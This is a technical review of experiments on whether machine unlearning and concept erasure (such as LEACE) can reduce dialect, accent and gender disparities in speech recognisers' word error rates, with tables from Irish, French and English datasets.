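Removing any one dialect from the balanced set raised the WERs for speakers of the other two by 2.3 to 5.6 points. Some of this increase came from losing about a third of the data. As a control for that loss, Lonergan and colleagues cut the balanced set to about 37 hours. Compared with this control, one of the six WERs improved. Munster speakers had a WER of 33.0% without Ulster, down from 34.1%. But the set without Ulster had 16 hours of Munster speech and the control had 11, so the improvement may have come from the extra Munster speech and not from the absence of Ulster.

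Removing Munster speech hurt Connacht speakers more than removing Connacht speech hurt Munster speakers. Relative to the size-matched control, Connacht speakers lost 3.9 points without Munster speech, nearly as much as the 4.9 they lost without their own. Munster speakers lost 12.1 points without their own dialect but only 0.6 without Connacht's. So an engineer could not use a dialect's share of the hours alone to predict how much harm forgetting it would do.

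The experiment with added speech is even closer to the unlearning proposal when read in reverse. Munster is over-represented in the set with 30 extra hours of Munster speech, supplying 46 of the 83.5 hours. Removing those 30 hours leaves the small balanced set, so the recogniser trained on that set is the retrained reference for unlearning them. The range in WER across dialects falls from 10.9 points to 6.7, but WER rises from 34.5% to 37.4% for Ulster, from 28.2% to 32.5% for Connacht and from 23.6% to 30.7% for Munster. This is levelling down in a real recogniser, and here the worst-served group, Ulster, loses accuracy too. Removing the extra Ulster or Connacht hours also raises WER for all three dialects.

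Lonergan and colleagues fine-tuned one model per training set and report no significance tests, so a difference of half a point means little. But the differences are consistent enough in direction that chance is unlikely to explain them. The researchers present the removals as a way to diagnose dialect bias and decide what new recordings to collect, and say they are not meant as a reason to limit training sets.

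### Swapping out men, majority accents and age groups

Two experiments with LibriSpeech varied the share of men and women. Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier (2021), in *Investigating the Impact of Gender Representation in ASR Training Data*, trained recognisers from scratch and tested them on 40 new speakers, with these WERs in per cent:

| Training recordings | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| 1,145 by women, 2,671 by men | 10.9 | 8.3 |
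| 1,908 by women, 1,908 by men | 11.0 | 9.1 |
| 2,671 by women, 1,145 by men | 9.6 | 8.3 |
| 2,671 by women | 10.9 | 12.7 |
| 2,671 by men | 14.7 | 9.1 |

LibriSpeech's training data has exactly 2,671 recordings by women. The women-only recogniser was therefore trained on the 70% women mix with all the men's recordings removed and not replaced. Women's WER rose from 9.6% to 10.9%, so the men's recordings had been improving recognition of women's speech.

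A comparison with the full corpus supports the same conclusion. The recogniser had a mean WER of 4.2% when trained on all 5,466 recordings, slightly more than half of which were made by men. Garnerin and colleagues don't split that figure by gender, but women read 49 of the 87 test recordings, so their mean WER can't have exceeded about 7.5%, even if the men's was zero. When the training data included no men, the women's mean WER was 10.9%.

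The choice of speakers mattered about as much as their gender. Two recognisers trained on different random selections of recordings, each with equal numbers from men and women, had WERs of 9.3% and 7.7%. Making a recogniser forget half the data from a dominant dialect might therefore give noticeably different results depending on which half.

ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology*, fine-tuned Whisper-small on eleven mixes of women's and men's speech, from no women to no men, each with 2,671 recordings. Women's recordings replaced men's, so the change should favour women more than removing men's recordings alone would. With no women in the fine-tuning data, WER was 8.5% for women and 8.4% for men. With 50% women it was 8.5% and 8.9%; with 70%, 7.5% and 7.7%; with 80%, 9.6% and 10.2%; and with only women, 7.6%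 and 9.5%. As the share of women increases, a straight line fitted to all eleven results stays almost flat for women and rises by about one percentage point for men. They identify 60–70% women as the best compromise, but with one run per mix and 33 test speakers, the variation between mixes looks more like noise than an optimum.

Gender is a weak test of the competition argument, though, because men and women who read the same kind of book seldom use one sound for different words. Accent is a better one. Maison and Estève (2023), in *Some voices are too common*, fine-tuned a French wav2vec 2.0 model on different selections of 50,000 utterances, about 71 hours, from Common Voice. In the pool they drew from, 83% of the utterances labelled by gender came from men, and most of those labelled by accent were "French of France". Their WERs, in per cent, include these:

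| Fine-tuning speech | Speakers | Women | Men | French of France | Other accents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 5,275 | 16.3 | 14.3 | 12.6 | 17.4 |
| Men only | 598 | 17.7 | 14.7 | 13.0 | 19.1 |
| Half women, half men | 598 | 17.0 | 14.6 | 13.0 | 18.6 |
| Women only | 598 | 16.9 | 15.3 | 13.4 | 18.5 |
| French of France only | 432 | 17.4 | 15.1 | 12.8 | 19.5 |
| Half French of France, half other accents | 432 | 17.3 | 14.9 | 13.4 | 18.0 |
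| Other accents only | 432 | 17.8 | 15.2 | 14.0 | 17.6 |
| Equal shares of gender, age and accent groups | 1,079 | 16.1 | 14.3 | 12.8 | 16.9 |

Replacing the remaining men in the half-and-half mix with women lowered women's WER by 0.1 points and raised men's by 0.7. The mix of accents did make a difference. Replacing half of the French-of-France speech with other accents lowered WER for speakers of those other accents from 19.5% to 18.0%, and replacing the rest lowered it to 17.6%. Most of the gain came from the first half of the swap, which introduced the minority accents into the data, a step that has no equivalent in unlearning.

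Compared with the random sample, training only on other accents narrowed the accent gap from 4.8 points to 3.6, but recognition got worse for both groups. That decline shouldn't be attributed entirely to the missing majority accent, because the number of speakers also fell from over 5,000 to 432, and Maison and Estève had to repeat some utterances to fill the set.

Surprisingly, matching the age group of the training speakers to that of the test speakers brought almost no benefit. Seniors had a WER of 14.5% when the model was fine-tuned only on people in their fifties and above, 13.5% when it was fine-tuned only on people in their thirties and forties, and 13.4% with the random sample. Middle-aged speakers had a WER of 14.5% with middle-aged voices only and 13.7% with the random sample. Young speakers had 16.0% with young voices only and 16.1% with the random sample.

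The set with equal shares gives the most encouraging evidence for cutting back a dominant group. Although it had a fifth of the speakers, it matched the random sample for men, and WER was only 0.2 points worse for French-of-France speakers. The gains for women and for other accents were not statistically significant. Spreading the 50,000 utterances over all 6,756 available speakers worked better, lowering the average WER across the groups from 14.8% to 14.4%. In the full training data, one volunteer had recorded 7% of all utterances and ten volunteers had recorded a quarter. If a model has to forget something, removing repeated recordings by the most prolific speakers would probably harm accuracy less than removing a dialect.

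Maison and Estève think the remaining bias comes from pretraining, which used mostly male speech and almost no minority accents. Forgetting fine-tuning recordings would not change that data. *Don't speak too fast* (2021) varied the gender mix during self-supervised pretraining and found that balanced data generally worked best. However, models pretrained mostly on one gender matched or outperformed the balanced ones when the data included a small amount of speech from the other. This suggests that including some speech from a group matters more than reducing the amount from everyone else. As *A Study of Gender Impact in Self-supervised Models* (2022) points out, the experiments did not include transcription, so the result may not hold for WER.

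### Evidence from image models

Image research offers the boldest claims for unlearning as a remedy for bias. The abstract of *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning* reports reductions in disparity of up to 97% with "minimal accuracy loss". The results behind it are less impressive. The measure is demographic parity, which compares how often a model gives each group a positive prediction, whether or not the prediction is right. The three tests were bird species photographed at different distances, pictures of birds with an artificial red patch in one corner, and smile detection in a collection with about 60,000 smiling women and 10,000 smiling men:

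| | Original accuracy | Retrained without the forget set | Unlearning method with the best parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to bird | 78.7% | Gap 95% smaller, accuracy 63.0% | Gap 95% smaller, accuracy 65.1% |
| Red patch | 85.5% | Gap 83% smaller, accuracy 75.7% | Gap 30% smaller, accuracy 79.0% |
| Smiles | 94.2% | Gap 30% larger, accuracy 92.3% | Gap 97% smaller, accuracy 50.9% |

The 97% improvement comes from gradient ascent, which reduced a smile detector's accuracy to about chance, and a detector that guesses treats men and women alike. Retraining, which the unlearning is meant to imitate, widened the gap between men and women in smile detection. SCRUB kept accuracy at 91.0% and cut the parity gap by 58%, but the gap in error rates, which is the one that matters in speech recognition, grew by 71%.

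The red patch is the most favorable case for unlearning because retraining removed most of the disparity. The bias there was a shortcut confined to identifiable images. Engineers can sometimes mask the part of an image that carries a sensitive attribute without destroying the rest, as Lin and colleagues note, but an accent isn't confined to one part of a recording.

In *Group-robust Machine Unlearning*, De Min, Roy and colleagues (2025) measured how removing a group's data affects accuracy for that group. They removed 90% of the pictures of two groups from a face dataset. Accuracy barely changed for women without blond hair, whose share of the data fell from 44% to 7%, but it dropped about 20 points for blond men, who had been under 1% of the data. So a dominant group may be able to lose much of its data with little loss of accuracy. But there is little sign that other groups gain. When the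 researchers retrained an age classifier without half of the pictures of African Americans in their twenties, accuracy fell from 71.2% to 58.7% for that group and from 57.2% to 56.5% over the whole test set.

The proposed remedy is to sample the group's remaining pictures more often until the group regains its original share of training. This restored accuracy for the age group to 69.6%. The remedy protects people who ask for deletion, but applying it to an over-represented dialect would restore the dominance that the engineer set out to reduce.

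Approximate methods may have particular trouble forgetting an over-represented dialect. *GENIU* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that methods that use generated stand-ins for data that is no longer available have trouble forgetting a majority class. *Easy to Learn, Yet Hard to Forget* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues) finds that biases a model has learned can severely undermine unlearning.

In the CLIP experiment by Haruna and colleagues, suppressing the "young woman" label raised accuracy for old women by 60 to 71 points in all three versions of the model. Much of that rise follows automatically from the forced choice among four labels, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that forgetting helps a badly served group. In the simplest method, the researchers deleted one label and left the scores of the other three unchanged. Any old woman whom CLIP had labelled "young woman" was then labelled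 correctly if "old woman" had been her second-best label, although the model had learned nothing about old women. All 10,331 young women in the test set were mislabelled because their correct label was no longer available. In the version with the largest rise, the model gained about 1,400 correct labels and lost about 10,200.

Which group the displaced faces shift to depends on the model. CLIP's average representation of young women is closer to that of old women (a similarity of 0.945, where 1 means the same direction) than to that of young men (0.885), so the displaced faces tend to be classified as old women. But Haruna and colleagues did not retrain CLIP or remove any training data, and they tested forgetting only one group in one collection.

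In CLIP, the group closest to the deleted one gained because their labels had been competing. A speech recogniser doesn't output dialect labels, so forgetting Munster speech doesn't automatically correct Connacht transcripts. The nearest equivalent is a sound that corresponds to different words in different dialects. If the dominant dialect's word becomes less probable, the next most probable word replaces it, but that may not be what the speaker said. Similarity to the forgotten group can also hurt. In the Irish experiments, removing Munster speech worsened recognition of the closely related Connacht dialect by 3.9 points relative to the size-matched control, but of the more distant Ulster dialect by only 0.8, because Connacht speakers had been benefiting from the Munster recordings.

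## What happens when unlearning methods are applied to speech models?

Even if retraining a recogniser without part of a dominant dialect did help other speakers, an engineer would still need an algorithm that reproduces the effect of retraining without damaging the rest of the model. Researchers have tried several on speech models since 2025, mostly to protect privacy. The standard methods usually either damaged the whole model or removed very little of what they targeted. Some newer methods are much more selective, but they make the model fail on the chosen speech, which a model retrained without that speech would often still recognise.

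No published study appears to have made a speech recogniser unlearn an over-represented dialect and then reported word error rates (WERs) by group. The nearest experiments remove keywords, memorised phrases, individual speakers or an accent label. Two other papers are further from transcription. *Towards Machine Unlearning for Paralinguistic Speech Processing* (Chetia Phukan, Girish and colleagues, 2025) covers emotion recognition and depression detection. *Retain-Free Machine Unlearning for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) proposes a method that needs only the data to be forgotten, which would suit a company that no longer has the rest of its training data.

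### Keywords and speaker identities

Cheng and Amiri tested five algorithms on two tasks. In keyword spotting, a network assigns a short recording to one of 12 classes, and the dataset had 85,000 recordings. In speaker identification, a network picks who is speaking from 1,211 people, and the dataset had 148,000 recordings. The results are averages over seven networks: two sizes of Whisper, two of wav2vec 2.0 and three of HuBERT, another self-supervised speech model.

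The first experiments tested whether the algorithms could remove the influence of chosen recordings. The forget set was a random 1% to 10% of the data, so other recordings of the same keywords and speakers stayed in the retain set. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| | Keywords, new recordings | Keywords, forgotten | Keywords, retained | Speakers, new recordings | Speakers, forgotten | Speakers, retained |
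|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.1 | 97.4 | 99.8 | 68.6 | 85.6 | 87.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 7.1 | 12.3 | 52.5 | 9.2 | 11.3 | 15.1 |
| Random labelling | 90.4 | 95.1 | 99.8 | 59.5 | 33.4 | 42.7 |
| SalUn | 90.4 | 95.3 | 99.7 | 58.7 | 33.6 | 47.2 |
| SCRUB | 8.5 | 11.2 | 72.2 | 47.3 | 49.5 | 49.8 |
| Bad teaching (two teachers) | 8.6 | 10.7 | 72.7 | 52.7 | 49.5 | 55.6 |

Gradient ascent reduced keyword accuracy on new recordings from 96.1% to 7.1%, about what guessing among 12 answers would give. Accuracy fell less on the retained recordings, which the networks had seen in training. SCRUB and bad teaching also reduced keyword accuracy more on new recordings than on retained ones. A developer who checked only the retained training data would therefore have underestimated the loss of accuracy for new users.

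Random labelling kept 90.4% accuracy on new keyword recordings, but accuracy on the forgotten ones fell only from 97.4% to 95.1%. Cheng and Amiri count this as a failure because they want an unlearned model to do no better than chance on the forget set. That target is doubtful when the forget set is a random sample. A network retrained without those recordings would still learn the same keywords from the others, and would probably recognise the forgotten recordings about as well as new ones, roughly 96% of the time. By that standard, 95.1% is close to correct, and the fault of random labelling is instead that accuracy on new recordings fell by almost six points. In speaker identification, the corresponding target is about 69%, and all five methods fell well below it.

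As a separate check, a membership inference attack was used to test whether the model still treated the forgotten keyword recordings as training data. Before unlearning, the attack classed 17% of them as unseen, and after random labelling it classed 39% as unseen. No method raised this figure above 53%. Cheng and Amiri do not report results for a model retrained without these recordings, so it is unclear how high the figure should have been.

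They also tried to remove the ability to recognise whole keywords or whole speakers. A very low score on what was forgotten is the right target here, because a network trained without a keyword would not have learned to output it. But the damage to everything else was worse. Random labelling cut accuracy on forgotten keywords to 24.2%, and it also cut accuracy on retained keywords from 99.8% to 63.1%. After bad teaching, the networks recognised the forgotten keywords more often (53.2%) than the retained ones (46.6%).

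Cheng and Amiri strengthened forgetting by weighting each recording according to whether its loss was above or below a running average. This reduced accuracy on the forget set from 44.7% to 17.3%. They do not report how the weighting affected accuracy on other recordings, which may also have fallen.

### What a retrained model scores on forgotten speakers

Koudounas, Savelli and colleagues (2025), in *Alexa, can you forget me?*, did train the retrained references. Their networks classify the intent of a spoken command, such as a request to play music, in English, Italian, German or French. The forget set was all the recordings from a few speakers, about 2.5% to 5% of the data, so this too tests removing the influence of chosen recordings. The researchers scored each network with the macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1, penalises both missed and false labels, and gives every intent equal weight.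 These are some of the scores on the forgotten speakers' recordings:

| | English, simple commands | English, varied commands | Italian | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.894 | 0.841 | 0.572 |
| Retrained reference | 0.997 | 0.711 | 0.568 | 0.529 | 0.460 |
| Further training on the retain set | 0.999 | 0.970 | 0.671 | 0.548 | 0.465 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.976 | 0.986 | 0.868 | 0.726 | 0.349 |
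| Gradient ascent plus retain-set training | 0.994 | 0.995 | 0.001 | 0.567 | 0.008 |
| SCRUB | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.357 | 0.780 | 0.532 |

The English columns are for wav2vec 2.0, and the others are for XLS-R, a multilingual relative. The retrained networks never scored near chance on speakers they had not heard. They recognized those speakers' simple English commands almost perfectly, so unlearning had practically no accuracy to remove. On the varied English commands, the target was 0.711, close to the retrained network's score of 0.707 on speakers in the test set.

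No algorithm consistently came close to the target. Combining gradient ascent with training on the retain set came close in German but made the networks useless for the forgotten speakers in Italian and French. In German and French, training for one more pass over the retain set, with no forgetting step, came closest.

Koudounas and colleagues rank plain gradient ascent highest overall, but their composite score rewards speed and omits accuracy on the forgotten speakers. Gradient ascent ran between 200 and 1,700 times faster than retraining, which matters to a company that receives deletion requests every day. A developer reducing a dialect's influence would run unlearning only once or twice, and would have more reason to care how closely the result matched retraining.

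### A more selective method

The collateral damage that Cheng and Amiri found is not inevitable in speech. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *QR-Erase*, took up the same speaker identification task, with a newer collection of recordings, HuBERT, and Qwen3-Omni, an Alibaba model that processes both speech and text. Instead of running training backwards, they fine-tune the model on the forget set, record how the weights W of each layer change, and subtract part of that change. If T is the matrix of changes and the columns of Q are the main directions in which the weights change during fine-tuning on the retain set, the new weights are

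W′ = W − (I − QQᵀ)T

where I is the identity matrix. The term in brackets removes from T whatever lies along the retain set's directions, so the subtraction takes away only what is peculiar to the forget set. One version applies it only to layers where fine-tuning on the forget set caused above-average change.

With this version, Qwen3-Omni's accuracy on a random 10% of recordings fell from 94.4% to 15.7%. Accuracy fell less on retained recordings, from 93.7% to 86.3%, and on the test set, from 94.1% to 85.9%. An answer counted as correct if the right speaker was among the model's five best guesses. SCRUB left accuracy between 52% and 58% on all three sets. HuBERT's accuracy on retained recordings fell more, from 83.7% to 69.6%.

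This is a large advance in selectivity, but it isn't evidence that the method imitates retraining. Before unlearning, Qwen3-Omni did equally well on forgotten, retained and test recordings. Retraining without the forgotten recordings would probably have left its accuracy on them near 94%, since the same speakers had other recordings in the retain set. After unlearning, that accuracy was 15.7%, so the model fails on recordings of people it can otherwise identify. The score makes more sense when the aim is to remove whole speakers. In that experiment, accuracy fell from 87.1% to 16.4% on forgotten speakers and from 87.4% to 83.3% on retained ones. However, this removes an ability, and removing the ability to recognise a dialect would be levelling down.

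Lizzo and Heck list demographic attributes among their topics for future study. One advantage of their subtraction for dialects is that it would protect whatever the forget set shares with the retain set. But the features unique to the dominant dialect include vowels and words that its own speakers need. The method would have to weaken these features only where they conflict with another dialect, and the formula doesn't separate those cases from the rest.

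### An accent label

Pathak and colleagues ran the experiment that sounds most like dialect unlearning. They trained a small network to identify a speaker's accent from a spectrogram, then used a method called QPAudioEraser to remove Spanish. The paper's title describes the method as "quantum-inspired", which refers to analogies, and it runs on ordinary computers. The method reverses the sign of the output weights for Spanish and shrinks them, relabels the Spanish recordings as equally likely to be any accent, and retrains the network on the altered labels. Finally, it mixes a little of the Spanish output weights into those of the other accents and vice versa.

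| | Accuracy on Spanish, % | Accuracy on retained accents, % |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100.00 | 95.94 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 8.33 |
| Fisher forgetting | 100.00 | 96.37 |
| QPAudioEraser | 0.00 | 88.74 |

Fisher forgetting, which alters the weights that matter most to the forgotten data, did not change the model's accuracy on Spanish accents. QPAudioEraser reduced it to zero, but also lowered accuracy on the other accents by about seven points. QPAudioEraser clearly succeeded in removing the ability to recognise a category, and zero is the right target because a network trained without Spanish accents would not have that label.

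The number of accents in the experiment is less clear. Pathak and colleagues describe ten in their results, nine of them retained, but list 13 in their set-up. The 8.33% after gradient ascent is one in twelve, which is what a network that always gave the same answer would average over twelve retained accents, so 13 may be the correct number. Some accents had as few as three recordings, so a single error could change their scores greatly.

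A larger limitation is that this network does not transcribe speech, so unlearning cannot make its transcripts more or less accurate for anyone. A speech recogniser uses the same outputs, the letters or word fragments of English, for every accent. It has no output for "Spanish" whose weights an engineer could reverse, so the first and last steps of QPAudioEraser have no obvious equivalent.

### Making a recogniser fail on one person

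Shamsian, Shaar and colleagues (2025), in *Go Beyond Your Means*, applied unlearning to Whisper-Tiny, a model that transcribes speech. They imagine a person asking that the system be unable to transcribe their voice. For each of five LibriSpeech speakers, they tried to remove the model's ability to transcribe that speaker, using 10% of the remaining training recordings as the retain set.

Their method, OrthoGrad, starts from the forgetting gradient g and subtracts every part of it that would interfere with a retained recording:

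g⊥ = g − Σ ⟨g, qᵢ⟩ qᵢ

The qᵢ are perpendicular directions that together span the gradients of the individual recordings in a retained batch, and ⟨g, qᵢ⟩ measures how far g points along each. A small step along g⊥ should leave the loss on every recording in the batch almost unchanged. Earlier methods protected only the batch's average loss, so one recording could get worse as long as another got better. OrthoGrad also adds some ordinary training on the retained batch and confines its changes to a small set of extra parameters. The average WERs, in per cent and capped at 100, were:

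| | Forgotten speaker, new recordings | Other speakers (test set) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.1 | 11.1 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 12.5 | 13.7 |
| Gradient ascent plus retain-set training | 94.9 | 85.9 |
| SCRUB | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Protecting the average gradient (GDR-GMA) | 94.8 | 32.5 |
| OrthoGrad | 98.5 | 14.0 |

Unlearning can make a recogniser fail almost completely on one voice while raising its WER for other people by only about three points, but SCRUB made it fail on everyone. Shamsian and colleagues give one average for the test set, so WER could have risen by much more than three points for a few people who sounded like the forgotten speaker. That would matter for a dialect, because many people share its features.

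Two details make the result less useful for reducing bias. Before unlearning, Whisper-Tiny had a WER of 11.1% on both the recordings chosen for forgetting (the forget set) and the test set. It had no visible advantage on the forget-set speakers to remove, so the whole rise to 98.5% is new damage. The researchers also stopped unlearning once WER on the forget set passed 75%, but found that it usually jumped past any reasonable threshold in a single step. Reducing the weight of a dominant dialect calls for a small, controlled change, perhaps a rise of one or two points in WER for its speakers, and a method this abrupt would be hard to stop at the right place.

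*Inference-Time Target Speaker Unlearning in LLM-Based Automatic Speech Recognition* describes a way to leave people out of meeting transcripts without changing the recogniser's parameters. The system represents what people say and who is speaking in separate streams. A small added network compares each moment of audio with voice samples from people who have opted out, and suppresses the content stream where they match. It works even for people whose voices were not in the network's training data.

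The method only partly suppresses opted-out speakers. In English meetings, the share of their words that appeared in the transcript in the right order fell from 72.3% to 48.2%. In Mandarin meetings, the share of characters fell from 73.6% to 27.3%. Error rates for everyone else rose by 1.2 points in English and 2.3 points in Mandarin, but by 8.6 points in the Mandarin segments where an opted-out speaker talked over someone else. The method filters the recogniser's output and doesn't remove the influence of any training data, so it doesn't test any form of dialect unlearning that could help other speakers.

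### Memorised phrases and their neighbours

Recognisers built on large language models can memorise wording as well as voices. Liu (2025), in *Unlearning LLM-Based Speech Recognition Models*, measured this memorisation on LibriSpeech and used gradient ascent to erase targeted phrases, reporting a good balance between privacy and accuracy. Erasing phrases removes the influence of particular training examples, but no list of phrases would cover a general preference for standard grammar.

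A later experiment by the same researcher shows where the damage from forgetting tends to fall. Liu (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Speech Question Answering in Large Audio-Language Models*, taught a speech model invented facts about some 800 fictitious people. Half the questions asked for private details such as phone numbers, and half for harmless ones such as hobbies. The aim was to forget the private half. A separate set of general audio questions tested the model's other abilities. The percentages of questions answered correctly were:

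| | Private facts | Harmless facts about the same people | General audio questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 19.5 | 63.1 | 61.9 |
| Retrained without the private facts | 0.3 | 65.4 | 59.4 |
| Gradient ascent, 20 passes | 5.4 | 61.1 | 61.9 |
| Gradient ascent, 30 passes | 0.7 | 48.9 | 60.2 |
| Subtracting the weight changes for private facts | 0.9 | 28.4 | 60.7 |

Both methods almost matched the retrained model on private facts, but only by erasing much of the model's information about the same people's hobbies. General abilities hardly declined, so a developer who tested only those would have missed most of the harm.

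These percentages don't measure WER, because the model answers questions rather than transcribing speech. But unlearning did the most harm to material closely related to the forget set, so unlearning a dominant dialect could harm the other dialects of the same language. Retraining preserved the harmless facts, so the unlearning algorithms caused this damage. It would add to any harm from losing the data itself, such as the losses for Connacht speakers in the Irish experiments when Munster speech was missing.

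### Forgetting speakers and still transcribing them

Ok and colleagues come closest to what dialect unlearning needs, because they aim to have forgotten speakers transcribed as accurately as speakers who were never in the training data. They test removing the influence of chosen recordings by disrupting speaker information in the model's representations.

They fine-tuned a HuBERT recogniser on VCTK, a collection of read English. Five speakers formed the forget set, 95 the retain set, and eight others appeared only in testing. By comparing the original recogniser with a retrained one layer by layer, they found that traces of the forgotten speakers became clear at the encoder's sixth layer. There they attached a small network that learned to tell speakers apart, and located the centre c of each cluster of representations from the forgotten speakers. They then trained the encoder to reduce

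softplus((cos(z, c) − m) / τ)

Here z is the representation of a forgotten recording, and cos(z, c) is its similarity to the centre. The parameter m sets how much similarity to tolerate, and τ sets how sharply the penalty rises. Softplus is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and grows steadily for positive ones, so training pushes the recordings away from their old centres. Meanwhile, ordinary training on the retained speakers preserves transcription. Ok and colleagues call the method SAID.

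The table gives WERs in per cent on recordings not used in training. The last column gives the score of a membership inference attack on the forgotten speakers. This score should match the retrained reference's 52.7.

| | Forgotten speakers | Retained speakers | New speakers | Attack score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.90 | 7.75 | 7.69 | 60.1 |
| Retrained reference | 11.05 | 7.43 | 7.06 | 52.7 |
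| Further training on the retain set | 8.58 | 6.64 | 6.36 | 60.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 99.61 | 6.91 | 6.57 | 64.4 |
| SCRUB | 99.56 | 6.79 | 6.33 | 43.0 |
| Random labelling | 7.60 | 6.91 | 6.64 | 47.6 |
| Bad teaching | 7.86 | 6.98 | 6.47 | 53.4 |
| SAID | 9.55 | 7.60 | 7.30 | 52.6 |

SAID matched the retrained reference almost exactly on the attack and kept the forgotten speakers' transcripts usable. It moved their WER only about 30% of the way from the original model's to the retrained model's. This falls short if the aim is to imitate retraining, but it gives those speakers more accurate transcripts than retraining does. Bad teaching came nearly as close on the attack and had a lower WER than SAID for all three groups. Ok and colleagues prefer SAID because its WERs are closer to the retrained ones, but a developer concerned with fairness would probably choose bad teaching.

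New speakers had a lower WER after every kind of unlearning than with the original recogniser, but the improvement is explained by further training on the retain set, not by forgetting five people. That training alone lowered the WER for new speakers from 7.69% to 6.36%, and only SCRUB did better, by 0.03 points. A dialect experiment would need the same control, because most unlearning methods include some further training on the retain set, which could improve recognition of other dialects whether or not the model forgot anything.

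The retrained reference also did better than the original on new speakers, by 0.63 points, despite having less training data. Chance is a more likely explanation than removal helping other people by reducing competition between voices, because the test had eight speakers and no repeated training runs were reported.

Ok and colleagues balanced accents across the forget, retain and test sets. That was sensible for a study of individual privacy, but it did not test whether a recogniser can forget an accent, and they report no WER by accent. The forget set also contained only five of the 100 training speakers, and unlearning a dominant dialect could require forgetting a much larger share.

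## Can accent or gender be erased from a trained recogniser?

Unlearning aims to make a recogniser behave as if it had never been trained on certain recordings, whereas concept erasure targets an attribute such as accent or gender. An engineer looks for the part of the recogniser's representations that reveals the attribute and removes it during transcription. This usually leaves the recogniser's parameters unchanged, along with the influence of every training recording. Removing accent information might make a recogniser fairer, but it could also remove information needed to interpret vowels.

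### Finding and removing an accent direction

The engineer first trains a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a speaker's accent from the representations at one layer. Averaging a recording's representations over time gives a single list of numbers, e, and the probe learns which weighted sums of those numbers best distinguish the accents. The weights define directions in the space of possible representations. If the columns of a matrix U are k such directions, perpendicular to one another and of length one, projection replaces e with

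e′ = e − αUUᵀe

Uᵀe measures how far e extends along each accent direction, and multiplying by U turns those k measurements back into a vector with as many entries as e. The subtraction removes the whole accent component when α = 1 and half of it when α = 0.5.

Suppose a layer has only two numbers per recording, and the recogniser has to tell "see" from "say" for two groups of speakers. The average recordings lie at these points:

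| | Original | After projection (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, "see" | (3, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Group A, "say" | (1, −2) | (0, −2) |
| Group B, "see" | (8, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Group B, "say" | (4, −1) | (0, −1) |

Group A's overall average is (2, 0) and group B's is (6, 0), so the accent direction lies along the first number. Projection sets that number to zero, which makes the two averages the same. But the first number also helped separate the vowels. "See" and "say" were about 4.5 units apart in both groups before projection, and afterwards they are 4 units apart for group A and only 2 for group B.

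If individual recordings scatter around these points with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, the best possible boundary between the two words originally gives each group an error rate of 1.3%. After projection, the rate is 2.3% for group A and 15.9% for group B. Erasing accent has created a gap between the groups because the direction that carries accent also carries information about the vowel. If the vowels had differed only in the second number, projection would not have raised either group's error rate.

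### What LEACE guarantees

Projecting out the directions that one probe uses to detect an attribute may leave others that a second probe can find. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that an attribute is hidden from every linear classifier, meaning every classifier that decides by comparing weighted sums, if and only if all groups have the same average representation. A group's average weighted sum equals the weighted sum of its average representation, so when these representations are the same, no choice of weights helps distinguish the groups.

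Many edits make the averages coincide. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the representations least, as measured by the average squared change:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all the representations. The whitening matrix W rescales the data so that it varies equally in all directions, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. P keeps only the directions that correlate with the attribute after whitening. LEACE centres and whitens a representation, isolates the part that correlates with accent, reverses the whitening and subtracts the result.

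In the vowel example, with equal numbers of recordings for each group and word, LEACE would replace the first number with its best linear estimate from the second, rather than with zero. That estimate is 4 plus about 0.57 times the second number, so group B's "see" would move from (8, 1) to about (4.6, 1). Later layers would receive input closer to what they received in training, but the vowel information in the first number would still be gone, and group B's lowest possible error rate would still be 15.9%.

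Non-linear classifiers can still detect accent after LEACE. After erasure, group A's second number is usually near 2 or −2 and group B's is usually near 1 or −1, so a classifier that ignores the sign can often guess the accent from the number's size. The layers of a neural network are also non-linear and can use the same difference.

The guarantee also covers only the recordings used to fit the eraser. In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) fitted LEACE to HuBERT's representations of 40 speakers and tested it on 40 others, but considerable information about who was speaking remained. Fitting it to 1,172 speakers while still removing 40 directions helped only a little. Removing more directions, up to 700, hid the speakers better, but the removed directions contained more and more information about speech sounds.

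Speaker identity is fairly easy to separate from speech sounds. In *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023) found that the directions distinguishing speakers in the models' internal representations were nearly perpendicular to those distinguishing sounds. When they removed the speaker directions from one model, a speaker classifier's error rate rose from 0.45% to 82.3%, while the error rate for identifying speech sounds rose only from 25.2% to 25.4%. The directions that separated men from women carried some information about sounds. Accent is likely to be harder to separate than speaker identity or gender, because people can have higher or lower voices without using different vowels, but an accent consists largely of differences in vowels and consonants.

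### Erasing gender layer by layer

Krishnan, Abdullah and Klakow (2024), in *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations*, applied LEACE to large versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT that were already fine-tuned for speech recognition. They erased gender from the input to the first layer, then from the output of each layer in turn. They had to work in sequence because each edit changes what the next layer receives.

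Linear probes on the erased inputs identified gender little better than chance, but probes on the outputs of the early layers did almost as well as without erasure. Every layer except the last two converted non-linear traces of gender back into a form that a linear probe could detect. In those last two layers, gender information was concentrated in the first and last moments of a recording, which are often silent, so removing it disturbed few of the representations that carried words.

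The word error rates (WERs), in per cent, were:

| | Original | Gender erased from every layer |
|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, TIMIT | 23.96 | 24.18 |
| wav2vec 2.0, LibriSpeech | 2.76 | 2.77 |
| HuBERT, TIMIT | 19.23 | 21.57 |
| HuBERT, LibriSpeech | 2.07 | 2.90 |

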